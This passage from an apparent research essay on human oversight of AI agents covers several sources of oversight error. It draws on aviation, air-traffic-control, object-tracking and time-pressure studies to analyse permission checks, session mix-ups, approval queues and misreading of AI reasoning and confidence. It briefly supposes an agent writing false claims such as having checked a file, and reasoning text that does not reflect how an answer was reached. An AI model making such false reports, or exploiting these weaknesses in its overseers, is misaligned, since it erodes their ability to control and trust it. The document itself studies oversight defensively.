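Rushby argues that the method is worth using despite these gaps because it covers every sequence of events in the model, while test pilots can try only a small fraction of them. In hardware and communications design, a complete search of a simplified model has generally exposed more problems than partial testing of the real system. This advantage may not carry over fully to human users, because a simplified circuit is probably closer to a real circuit than a pilot modeled with one variable is to a real person.

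A further objection is that nobody can write a complete state machine for an AI agent, because nobody can list all the states of a language model or specify exactly when it will edit a file.

The software that decides whether an agent needs permission is often much simpler than the agent's language model. Anthropic describes a fixed order of checks for Claude Code: rules that block a tool, then the permission mode, then rules that allow a tool, then the developer's callback. A designer could describe these checks as a state machine and assume that the language model could request any action at any time.

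Rushby handled the aircraft's movements in much the same way. The model included physically impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before coming near it. If a check that covers these extra sequences finds no disagreement, there will be none in the sequences that can really happen. The extra sequences also cause some false alarms. For a coding agent, this means that a designer could prove that a prompt always appears before a file changes in a certain mode, without predicting what the language model will do.

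Auto mode is harder to analyse because the classifier is also an AI model. A designer could assume that it may approve or refuse any request, but the check would then show only that a prompt might not appear. Predicting which requests will go through requires testing the classifier.

An overseer also needs to understand more than the permission software. A state machine can show whether the agent will ask before editing a file, but not whether the user will take "all 41 tests pass" to mean that the program is correct. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a broader method of hazard analysis to systems with both human and automated controllers. The method examines who can give which commands and what feedback they receive, so designers can use it without first listing every state of the system.

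## Experiments on keeping track of which object is which

A state machine describes a single system, so checking one assumes that the user knows which system is on the screen. Someone watching several aircraft or AI agents can understand every mode and still attribute a report to the wrong aircraft or agent. The same problem arises in tracking software, and engineers have a standard way to handle it.

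### How tracking software matches measurements to objects

With a basic radar, data association means matching the unnamed points from each sweep to aircraft. The software keeps a record of each aircraft, called a track. For each track, a typical program uses the aircraft's last position and velocity to predict where it should be now. It draws a region called a gate around the prediction and considers only the measurements inside it. It then assigns measurements to tracks, often by choosing the combination with the smallest total distance between predictions and measurements.

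Suppose two aircraft at different heights fly towards each other along the same line, and the radar measures only how far along the line each one is. At the last sweep, A was at 10 km and moving forward 2 km per sweep, while B was at 13 km and coming back at the same speed. The program therefore predicts 12 km for A and 11 km for B. The new sweep returns three points, at these distances from the predictions:

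| | Point at 11.2 km | Point at 11.9 km | Point at 15.0 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, predicted at 12.0 km | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| B, predicted at 11.0 km | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.0 |

If the gate extends 1.5 km either side of a prediction, the point at 15.0 km falls outside both gates and may be noise or a new aircraft. The other two points fall inside both gates, so either point could belong to either aircraft. Matching 11.9 to A and 11.2 to B gives a total distance of 0.3 km, compared with 1.7 km for the reverse, so the program uses the first pairing and the tracks cross correctly.

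A cruder program that compared the new points with the last known positions would pair A with 11.2 and B with 11.9. It would show aircraft at the two correct positions but with their names swapped. Engineers call this an identity switch. They count these switches by replaying recordings in which they know the true identities, and they score them separately from position errors, because a program can get every position right and still swap the names of each pair that crosses.

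Prediction doesn't remove all the ambiguity. The same points could appear if both aircraft had begun to turn back, in which case the cruder program would be right. The longer the gap between measurements, the wider the gate has to be, and the more wrong candidates fit inside it. When positions alone leave the match ambiguous, an identifying code from the aircraft can resolve it.

### The match in the overseer's head

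Even if the software makes every match correctly, the person at the screen still has to connect each label with the aircraft they have in mind, and the software does not record that connection. On the Vincennes, anyone who missed the change in the airliner's track number could have looked up the wrong plane, and a count of the software's identity switches would not include that mistake.

Psychologists study how people keep track of which object is which by showing them moving shapes on a screen. Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, showed seven students ten identical crosses. One to five of the crosses flashed to mark them as targets, and then all ten moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds. The students kept their eyes on the centre of the screen and pressed a key if a target briefly turned into a square. With five targets, they still caught 85.6% of these changes.

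A second experiment tested whether people track objects as the cruder program would, by visiting each target in turn and picking the object nearest to where they last saw it. Eleven graduate students tracked four targets among eight crosses, which moved faster and stayed close together. The researchers calculated that this strategy would be right at most about 40% of the time, even on assumptions that favoured it. The students responded correctly to 87% of the target flashes. Predicting the targets' movement improved the simulated strategy only slightly, because the crosses changed direction so often that their current heading did not reliably predict where they would be next.

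Pylyshyn and Storm concluded that people follow several objects at once using a small set of mental pointers. But the students in their experiment only had to know whether a given cross was one of the targets, so mentally swapping two targets would not have lowered their scores.

Pylyshyn later tested that difference. In *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* (2004), he gave each target its own number or starting place and asked people afterwards which was which. They were poor at this even for targets they had tracked successfully. Ayare and Srivastava's *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* (2024) reports that after ten seconds of tracking, people picked out 70% of the targets but labelled only 30% correctly. People tended to lose track of which target was which when objects came close together, and they confused two targets with each other more often than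 a target with a nontarget.

Close passes may not be the only reason people mix up targets. Ayare and Srivastava had 12 people track two, three or four labelled targets that always stayed well apart, at speeds each person had shown they could follow. In trials where they found every target, people mislabelled about 6% of targets when tracking two, 15% when tracking three and 20% when tracking four. The figure for two is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers chose movements likely to cause confusion, modelled on a magician's shell game, so these rates are probably higher than ordinary movement would produce.

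### Objects that look different

Identical crosses are an extreme case, since most things people supervise look different or have names. Horowitz, Klieger and colleagues (2007), in *Tracking unique objects*, used cartoon animals. Eight animals moved around a grid of 20 cactuses for up to 20 seconds while observers tracked four of them, and then all eight hid behind cactuses. The researchers asked the observers either to click on where all four targets were hiding or to find a particular one, with a question such as "Where is the zebra?"

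To compare the two questions, the researchers converted scores into a capacity *k*, the number of targets a person was really tracking once lucky guesses were removed. If there are *t* targets and *a* hiding places, the chance of finding the zebra is

*k*/*t* + (1 − *k*/*t*) × 1/(*a* − *k*).

The first term covers cases where the zebra is among the tracked animals. Otherwise the person guesses among the remaining cactuses. In one experiment, capacity was 3.4 when observers had to find all the targets but 2.1 when they had to find a named one. By the formula, observers with a capacity of 2.1 would find the zebra about 55% of the time. The gap remained when observers did not know which question was coming, so they had not simply prepared differently for the two questions.

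Distinct appearances helped people keep track of the targets. Capacity for finding all four targets was 3.1 when every animal was different and 2.5 when all eight were identical. But when each target had an identical twin among the nontargets, capacity was 2.3, no better than with identical animals. Horowitz and colleagues thought people used an animal's appearance to find it again after losing track, which fails if another animal looks the same.

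### Similar call signs

Evidence about names comes from air traffic control, where controllers and pilots address each aircraft by its call sign, usually an airline's name and a flight number. Flight Safety Foundation's *Close Calls* (2006) describes a study of 535 communication incidents in European airspace. Similar call signs contributed to 33% of them, and a change of radio frequency, the next most frequent factor, contributed to 12%. Like counts of accidents, these percentages don't measure the rate of mistakes.

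Many of the similarities come from how airlines number their flights. Cardosi's (2010) presentation *Similar Call Signs* cites a British analysis of 437 reports in which 88% of the confusions were between flights of the same airline. Some airlines give flights from one airport the same first digit. Cardosi classed four-digit numbers as highly confusable if three digits matched in the same positions, as in 6887 and 6837, or if the middle two were transposed, as in 6877 and 6787.

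Including letters in call signs seems to reduce errors. In the British data, call signs ending in two letters, such as 2AB, made up 14% of all call signs but 4% of the errors. Call signs with digits alone accounted for 65% of flights and 81% of reports. Relative to their numbers, all-digit call signs appeared in reports more than four times as often as those ending in two letters. The comparison wasn't controlled, and airlines using letters may also have differed in their routes or in how crowded their frequencies were.

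Cardosi also reports that pilots answer about 1% of controllers' transmissions with a different call sign from the one the controller used. People correct only about half of these discrepancies, though harm very rarely follows. The intended pilot can garble a call sign, so this 1% is not the rate at which people confuse two aircraft.

*Correlation of similar call-signs aircraft and human error in ATC* (Moon, Choi and Kim, 2010) reports a Korean experiment in which 52 current or former controllers handled 20 simulated aircraft every 15 minutes, with one, two or three cases of similar call signs. The average number of errors of all kinds rose from 8.1 with one case to 9.4 with three. But controllers rarely used an inaccurate call sign, and the number of times they did so didn't change significantly. They more often failed to challenge a pilot who repeated an instruction incompletely. Perhaps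 the effort of keeping the names apart left less attention for other checks, but the experiment did not test this. It also had no condition without similar call signs, so it can't show whether one case leads to more errors than none.

### One operator with several drones

Someone controlling several drones at once has to answer to several call signs. Amaddio, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *The Cognition of Multi-Aircraft Control (MAC)*, had 21 people monitor five or seven call signs out of 13. A radio call came every five seconds. If it was for one of their aircraft, they looked up a number on a grid and typed it. Otherwise they typed zero. In half the trials, a fifth of the calls were for aircraft the person had controlled in the previous trial but no longer did.

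| Call signs to answer | Accuracy without old call signs | Accuracy with old call signs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.7% | 97.1% |
| 7 | 94.1% | 91.7% |

The researchers had expected the old call signs to cause confusion, but people with five aircraft did better when they heard the old call signs than when they didn't. Practice may explain this, because the trial with old call signs always came second. People with seven aircraft may have done worse when they heard the old call signs, but the difference was not statistically significant. The errors also include typing mistakes and wrong grid squares. The participants had a list of their call signs on the wall and no other work to do, so a busy operator might do worse.

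More recent work on drones concentrates on workload and on the operator's overall picture. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality table for supervising drone fleets, criticises interfaces that split information among camera feeds, data panels and flat maps. The operator then has to work out which feed belongs to which symbol on the map. Researchers often estimate how many drones one person can control, a number called fan-out, by dividing the time a drone stays active by the time the operator must spend on it. If each drone needs ten seconds of attention per minute, the estimate is six. This calculation doesn't account for instructions sent to the wrong drone.

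Researchers also ask operators to estimate how many aircraft a person can manage well. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), people who had completed four simulated drone missions gave estimates for managing drones with and without an advising agent. The participants in the call-sign experiment thought they could comfortably monitor about six aircraft. Such estimates measure how busy people felt, but they leave out any mix-ups that nobody noticed.

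### Agent sessions

A person may run many agent sessions at once, each with its own conversation and task. One may work on its own branch, a separate line of changes to a program's code, while another uses a customer's account. Some act in a test environment and others in the live one. The software doesn't need gates or predictions to tell the sessions apart, because it can attach an exact identifier to every message. The overseer still has to connect each message to the right task, branch, account and environment. If two sessions both show the prompt "Delete the old invoices table?", approving the wrong one could destroy live data, much as the GitLab engineer did after confusing two servers.

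The capacities measured in the tracking experiments do not set a limit on how many sessions a person can supervise. Sessions don't drift across a screen, their names can stay visible, and an overseer who has lost track can usually stop and read. The call-sign evidence is closer to supervising sessions because it concerns names, but pilots and controllers mostly hear those names and have to respond within seconds.

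Some of the patterns may carry over, although the analogy needs testing. Knowing which six sessions are yours is easier than knowing which of the six is working on the invoices. People may swap sessions that are "close" in content, which could happen when two of them edit the same file. A team that names its branches "invoice-fix-1" to "invoice-fix-9" has the same numbering problem as the airlines. A distinctive name such as "zebra" would help only if the team didn't also use it for a session in another environment.

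### How small error rates add up

Suppose an overseer connects a message to the wrong task, branch, account or environment 1% of the time. The 1% is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, without a search for studies that measure mix-ups between agent sessions, and none of the experiments above supplies such a rate. If each reference has the same chance *p* of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mix-up in *n* references is

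1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

An approval that depends on all four references would then involve a mix-up 3.9% of the time. Over 25 such approvals, or 100 references, the chance of at least one mix-up rises to 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the overseer could make only about one mistake in 2,000 references.

The 63% depends only on what happens up to the first mix-up, so becoming more careful afterward would not lower it. Catching mix-ups before they do harm would reduce the damage but not the number of mix-ups.

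The assumption of independence matters more. An overseer who has the wrong session in mind will probably also get the branch, account and environment wrong. Suppose the 100 references come in ten blocks of ten, and the overseer has a 1% chance of getting each whole block wrong but otherwise makes no mistakes. The chance of any mix-up falls to just under 10%. The overseer still averages one error per 100 references, but the errors come ten at a time.

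## Experiments on reading displays under time pressure

The 1% error rate in that calculation would probably rise if the overseer had to hurry. *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans* reports an experiment in which 21 people judged which way a cloud of dots was mostly moving. With no time limit, they typically took 1.2 seconds and were right 86.8% of the time. When they faced a heavy penalty for taking longer than 1.4 seconds, they typically took 0.7 seconds and were right 77.8% of the time. The dots were equally hard to judge in both conditions.

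### How a deadline gives expectation more weight

Psychologists often explain this trade-off with an evidence-accumulation model, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to decide. *What can evidence accumulation modelling tell us about human social cognition?* describes the model's main quantities. The starting point is what the person already expects, the drift rate is how fast the evidence builds up, and the threshold is how much the person needs before answering. A lower threshold gives faster answers and more mistakes. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014), in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, explain why people facing a deadline should lower their threshold as time runs out, so that they answer in time even if the evidence is weak.

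With a lower threshold, the starting point has more influence on the decision. Suppose an overseer believes, at odds of 8 to 1, that an AI agent is in rehearsal mode. The status line correctly shows that it is live, but the text is small and the screen is crowded, so the overseer reads it in a series of brief samples. Each sample has a two-thirds chance of being correct and doubles the odds in favour of the mode it indicates. After two samples that both indicate "live", the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of rehearsal, and an overseer who has to answer then will overrule an accurate display. After five samples that all indicate "live", the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of live.

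Some samples will point the wrong way, so we also need the chance of ending up with the wrong answer. Let *θ* be the number of doublings the overseer requires before answering, and *s* the number by which expectation already favours the wrong answer. The chance of a wrong answer is

(2^(*s* − *θ*) − 2^(−2*θ*)) / (1 − 2^(−2*θ*)).

If a careful overseer requires odds of 64 to 1 (*θ* = 6) and a hurried one requires 16 to 1 (*θ* = 4), the model gives these error rates for an agent that is live:

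| Overseer's expectation | Careful | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| 8 to 1 for live | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 8 to 1 for rehearsal | 12.5% | 49.8% |

Hurrying raises the error rate by about 4 percentage points for an overseer with no expectation about the mode, but by 37 points for one who expects the wrong mode.

Using the expectation can still be sensible. If eight agents in nine really are rehearsing, a hurried overseer who expects this has the same overall error rate, 5.9%, as one with no expectation, and needs only about a third as many samples. But about 94% of the errors made by the overseer with the expectation concern the one agent in nine that is live, which the overseer most needs to notice.

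*Perceptual bias is reduced with longer reaction times during visual discrimination* reports that biases were strong in fast decisions and much weaker in slow ones, regardless of how long the image stayed on the screen. Displaying a status line for longer may therefore not help an overseer who still answers quickly.

### Naval officers in simulated air defence

After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the US Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme tested officers in a simulated combat information centre, the room from which a warship's crew follows nearby ships and aircraft. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) reports ten pilot sessions of three scenarios each. Expert observers listed 148 errors. The largest group, 33 errors, involved losing track of the overall situation. In one scenario, team members repeatedly used a neutral aircraft's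 track number when they meant a hostile aircraft's, including in orders.

The main baseline experiment tested six pairs of officers, each a commanding officer and a tactical action officer. Naval personnel working for the researchers filled the other posts. According to *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996), each of the four scenarios lasted about 25 minutes and included 11 to 14 contacts that needed attention, plus background traffic. Across the teams and scenarios, the researchers counted an average of 14 errors that could have led to deaths or serious political embarrassment. The officers took only about half the actions their rules of engagement required.

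Most of these errors were failures to act, and an officer can fail to act after reading every display correctly. Others were closer to misreadings, such as reporting that an aircraft had turned away when it was still approaching. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) also reports that officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, mixed up climbing and descending aircraft, and attached past events to the wrong aircraft. Some kept their first assessment of a threat throughout a scenario despite new information, as the model would predict for someone with a strong expectation and little time.

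Investigators suspected the same kinds of error on the Vincennes, and in these tests researchers recorded experienced officers making them. But no group worked through the same scenarios more slowly, so the tests can't show how many of the errors came from time pressure. The scenarios were also deliberately ambiguous and put a heavy load on memory, which the researchers blamed for many of the mistakes.

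### Missing what the screen shows

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to decide whether each luggage X-ray showed a gun or knife. After a brief view of the whole image, participants uncovered small parts of it with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much they searched.

People given 10 seconds were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 83.7% for those given 5 seconds. The hurried group missed more weapons and, to a lesser extent, raised more false alarms. When there was no weapon, they uncovered less of the image before answering. A hurried screener who calls a bag safe after searching only part of it has made a wrong-scope error, even though the X-ray is accurate. Counting a timeout as a "no weapon" answer probably inflated the number of misses.

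Expectation mattered more under time pressure, as the model predicts. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons appeared in the same quarter of the image. When people had 5 seconds, their accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher for weapons in that quarter than elsewhere, but there was no difference when they had 10 seconds.

In half of the trials, an automated aid indicated whether the bag contained a weapon, and it was right 85% of the time. The hurried group did not rely on it noticeably more than the others did. Rieger and colleagues suggest that people had little reason to use the aid, since they were slightly more accurate without it (88.3%) than with it (86.3%). This explanation fits the unhurried group better than the hurried one. On a measure of the ability to tell dangerous bags from safe ones, the aid alone scored 2.59, the unhurried group 2.81 and the hurried group 1.96,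 so the hurried group could have gained by following the aid more often.

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two experiments in which people also failed to make full use of a better aid. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray, and worked alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. Those with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. If we measure performance by the number of correct answers, they must have rejected right advice more often than they corrected wrong advice. Time pressure reduced the performance of people working without an aid. It also reduced the performance of people with an aid when the advice came before their own inspection, but not when it came afterwards.

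### Following wrong advice

Time pressure could make people accept more false statements without making them reject more true ones, or the reverse. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people followed wrong advice. Participants used a set of rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The AI scored 70%, because an inferior medicine earned half a point.

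In an experiment with 316 people, half worked with timers on the screen. One timer showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, but nothing happened if a person took longer.

| Measure | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Score with AI advice shown first | 77% | 74% |
| Time per puzzle with advice shown first | 76 s | 41 s |
| Agreement with wrong or inferior advice shown first | 41% | 59% |
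| Agreement with wrong or inferior advice shown after the person's own answer | 36% | 44% |

When the advice came first, timers raised agreement with wrong or inferior advice by 18 percentage points. The AI may not have caused all of this increase, because hurried people made more mistakes even without advice and would sometimes have chosen the same bad medicine themselves. *When two wrongs don't make a right* (2025) examines a related problem, in which an inaccurate AI output reinforces a mistake that a pathologist has already made. Swaroop and colleagues did not report how often people rejected the best advice, so their results can't show whether time pressure made that error more or less common.

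Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found what looks like the opposite effect. Their participants solved spatial problems or estimated quantities, then saw an AI's suggestion. They were less likely to follow the suggestion when they had less time to consider it, and generally kept their first answer.

The difference may depend on whether people see the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer. Whichever comes first becomes the starting point, and a hurried person has little time to move away from it. Time pressure would then favour whichever came first, whether or not it was right.

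The effect of time pressure also depends on which step is rushed. Rieger and Manzey shortened the time for inspecting the X-ray, which probably left people with a weak first impression and more to gain from later advice. Cao and colleagues found that people followed advice less when they had less time to weigh it, while shortening the first look had different effects in different tasks. An overseer who has already formed an opinion from an agent's trace may therefore ignore a correct warning from a checking model if they have only two seconds to read it.

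### When relying on the aid improves results

Following advice more often can be a good response to a deadline. If a person copies the aid on a share *r* of decisions, chosen at random, and otherwise works alone, the expected score is

*r* × *q* + (1 − *r*) × *h*,

where *q* is the aid's score and *h* is the person's. Increasing *r* helps whenever *q* is greater than *h*. In the medicine experiment, the AI's 70% was only slightly better than the 66% that unhurried people scored alone, but far better than the 51% that hurried people scored. Their greater agreement with bad advice therefore came with only a small fall in their overall score, from 77% to 74%. Both figures are above the AI's own 70%, so people were not just copying it.

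Differences in time pressure and in the aid's reliability help to reconcile the luggage studies with earlier ones. Rieger and colleagues cite experiments by Rice and others in which extreme time pressure made people depend more on a highly reliable aid, which could offset the harm from hurrying. In the luggage studies, the aid was less reliable and the pressure milder, so people had less to gain from depending on the aid.

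A good overall score is not enough to show that oversight works, because the overseer's job is to catch the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent is right 98% of the time and a hurried overseer working alone would be right 90% of the time. The overseer would score higher by approving everything, but would catch none of the agent's mistakes. Wrong approvals may also do far more harm than wrong refusals, but the score counts them equally.

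The display can change how much people rely on an AI even when the task stays the same. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had 32 people select targets under time pressure with an AI's help, using either a flat map or an augmented-reality display that placed information within the scene. The augmented-reality display made it easier to match information to places, but it also led to more inappropriate reliance, mostly because people followed the AI too much. The study did not compare deadlines, so it doesn't show how much time pressure contributed.

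### Forty agents and one overseer

Suppose one person supervises 40 agents, and each asks for approval once every ten minutes. That makes four requests a minute, or 15 seconds for each, with no breaks. Someone who reads 240 words a minute could read 60 words in that time, but would have no time left to work out which agent sent the request or to think about the answer.

Whether 15 seconds is too short depends on the request. In *The moral decision making during human AI interaction*, people playing drone operators had 15 seconds to decide whether to attack in the low-pressure condition. The luggage screeners did well with 10 seconds. But people solving the medicine puzzles without timers took 76 seconds per puzzle, so a 15-second limit would allow only about a fifth of that time for an approval that needed similar reasoning.

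A long run of safe requests would make hurrying more dangerous. An overseer who expects 99 requests in 100 to be safe starts at odds of 99 to 1 in favour of approval. This is already beyond both thresholds in the earlier example, so the modelled overseer would approve without reading. Real overseers can demand more evidence when a mistake would be serious, but they might stop reading for the same reason.

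One objection to applying these experiments to AI oversight is that most agent work can wait. The crew of the Vincennes had about seven minutes to decide, whereas an overseer can usually leave a proposed change to a program until the next day. If requests can pile up without harm, these experiments give little reason to expect hurried mistakes.

But agents usually get less done when they have to wait. Suppose the overseer takes a minute over each request, and each agent stops until it gets an answer. Getting round all 40 agents then takes 40 minutes, so each one works for ten minutes and spends the other thirty waiting or under review. A company that pays for 40 agents gets the work of ten. Nobody has set a deadline, but the overseer and the people waiting for the work can see the queue.

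The experiments give some support to this reply. Hutchins and colleagues wrote that high workload itself left the naval officers short of time, and Rieger and colleagues warned that screeners may feel rushed when many passengers are waiting. The timers in the medicine experiment only recommended a pace, yet people worked almost twice as fast with them. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers. After working with the timers, they kept working in much the same hurried way without them. An overseer might likewise keep rushing after a busy hour, even when the queue is short.

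None of these studies tested people approving agents' requests, so the size of the effect in a real queue is unknown. An overseer could spend a minute on each request if ten agents each made requests at the same rate as before, or if 40 agents each made only one every 40 minutes.

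## Experiments on how people read correct AI answers and reasoning

An overseer with a full minute for each request can still misunderstand what an agent writes. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested people on short passages of AI reasoning about school arithmetic. Readers typically spent 44 seconds on each question, and spending longer did not make their answers more accurate.

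### Which sentences influenced a later one

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Levy and colleagues collected 30 texts in which two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, correctly solved 15 maths problems. They then tested whether readers could tell which earlier sentence in a text had influenced a later one.

To establish the correct answers, the researchers deleted a single earlier sentence and had the model write the later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. They turned off randomness in the model's word choice, so only the deletion could cause a change.

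Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question asked which one of four earlier sentences had influenced a later sentence, and showed how the later sentence would have begun without that influence. Participants averaged 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. On 25 questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was correct on only 40% of those questions (the paper's abstract gives 42%). Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing.

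In one example, the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader might instead expect it to depend on an earlier sentence that restates the problem and includes this distance.

The example also shows a weakness of the test. Deleting the restatement may have changed nothing because the model could still find the distance in the original problem. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down" may have changed only what the model wrote next, without affecting the solution. Someone who thinks the 60 metres came from the problem understands the arithmetic but gets the test question wrong. The low scores therefore show that people are poor at predicting the effect of a deletion, but they may still understand the argument.

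### Whether there is an accurate text to misread

A model may not reach its answer in the way its text suggests. Levy and colleagues cite arguments by Barez and colleagues and by Kambhampati and colleagues against treating reasoning text as a faithful explanation. If those arguments are right, a reader who gets the model's reasoning wrong may not have misread the text, because the text itself may be inaccurate.

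The deletion test partly answers this objection. Whatever happens inside the model, deleting a sentence either changes the later one or doesn't, so readers can be wrong about a definite fact. But nothing in the text shows which earlier sentence led to "Each sprint is 60 meters."

The rule used for the valve lamp at Three Mile Island, to judge a display by what its signal could support, also helps with reasoning texts. A reasoning text is an accurate record of the words the model wrote before its answer. An overseer who takes it as a complete account of what produced the answer has made a wrong-scope error. Believing a false claim in the text, such as "I checked this against the original file", is not a misreading. The experiment's 71% error rate does not measure how often people misread accurate outputs, because the experiment tested something the texts did not state.

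The objection matters less when an overseer uses the text to check the work, since anyone can confirm that 20% of 20 is 4, whether or not that line affected the answer. It matters more when the overseer wants to know why an agent did something. If an agent's reasoning mentions a customer's complaint and the agent then issues a refund, the overseer may conclude that the complaint caused the refund, and may wrongly expect the agent to refuse customers who don't complain.

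### Confidence that the wording leaves out

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, but its users normally see only text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well that text conveys the model's confidence to readers. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

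The researchers then compared these estimates with the model's own probabilities. The table shows how often a randomly picked correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly picked incorrect one, which would be 50% by guessing.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75.1% | 58.9% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 74.6% | 60.2% |
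| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 78.1% | 59.2% |

People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time and PaLM 2 only 50%. Someone who expected a model to do as well as usual would have been overconfident. The choice of questions would not explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

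Much of that gap comes from missing information rather than misreading, because the models' standard explanations gave readers no reliable signal of how confident the models were.

A second experiment, with 179 people, added such a signal by having the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The models also gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' confidence rose when the model said it was surer, as it should. But it also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34. If a model accurately says it is unsure, but a long explanation persuades the reader that it is probably right, the reader has misread an accurate output.

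The experiment can't show how often this happens, because the researchers varied the wording without regard to the model's confidence, so many of the statements were inaccurate. In the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, readers' estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better.

In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, the model was right in 39% of cases and they were right in 33%. So people rejected a correct answer in about 7% of all responses and replaced a wrong answer with a correct one in about 6%. These rejections are not necessarily misreadings, since someone can understand an answer and still think it is wrong.

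A model's confidence is not always accurate either. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

Even when a model expresses its uncertainty in words, readers may attach different numbers to those words. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces the median probabilities from a 2015 survey by Fagen-Ulmschneider. We can compare these medians with a scale of labels common in radiology reports, which Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave to radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*.

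| Phrase | Median in the survey | Range on the radiology scale |
|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | 90% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 70% | 70–90% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 30–50% |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 0–10% |

The survey and the radiology scale mostly agree, but "unlikely" means 20% in the survey and at least 30% on the scale. If an agent used the radiology scale to report that an update was "unlikely" to delete any data, the risk could be 40%, twice what an overseer who took the word to mean 20% would expect.

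Context also changes how people interpret these words. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of research on expressing uncertainty, people assign a higher probability to the same phrase when it describes a more common event or, among equally common events, one with more severe consequences. If deleting data and misspelling a filename were equally common, the overseer might therefore take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability for deleting data.

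Averages across many readers are more orderly. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues in which the average meanings of 35 expressions were spread fairly evenly from "impossible" to "definite". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people agree well enough on five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", for doctors and intelligence analysts to use them as standard scales. It also cites evidence that language models interpret such phrases broadly as people do, but that the models' existing beliefs about a statement distort the numbers they assign to the phrases.

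Without an agreed scale, the report is vague and it is hard to call either reader wrong. But if the agent's developer has defined "unlikely" as 30–50% and the overseer takes it to mean 20%, the overseer has misread the word.

### Understanding a number but giving it too little weight

Numbers avoid this ambiguity, but people may still use them poorly. Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five experts.

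Seeing the AI's estimates reduced the average difference between radiologists' assessments and the AI's by 18%, but did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The estimates improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

To explain this, the researchers modelled how radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own. Let *O* be the odds a radiologist would give without the AI, *F* the final odds, and *E* the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times more likely its estimate would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. The model is

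ln *F* = *b* × ln *E* + *d* × ln *O*.

Someone who correctly combined two independent pieces of evidence would have *b* = *d* = 1. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own.

Suppose a radiologist's own estimate is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply those odds by 16. The correct final odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. With the weights from the experiment, the radiologist ends up at about 38%.

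This radiologist may know exactly what the AI's number means but give it too little weight, and a clearer display would not correct that error. To distinguish underweighting from misreading, a researcher could ask what probability the AI gave before asking for the radiologist's own estimate. A radiologist who reports the AI's number correctly and then discounts it has understood the output.

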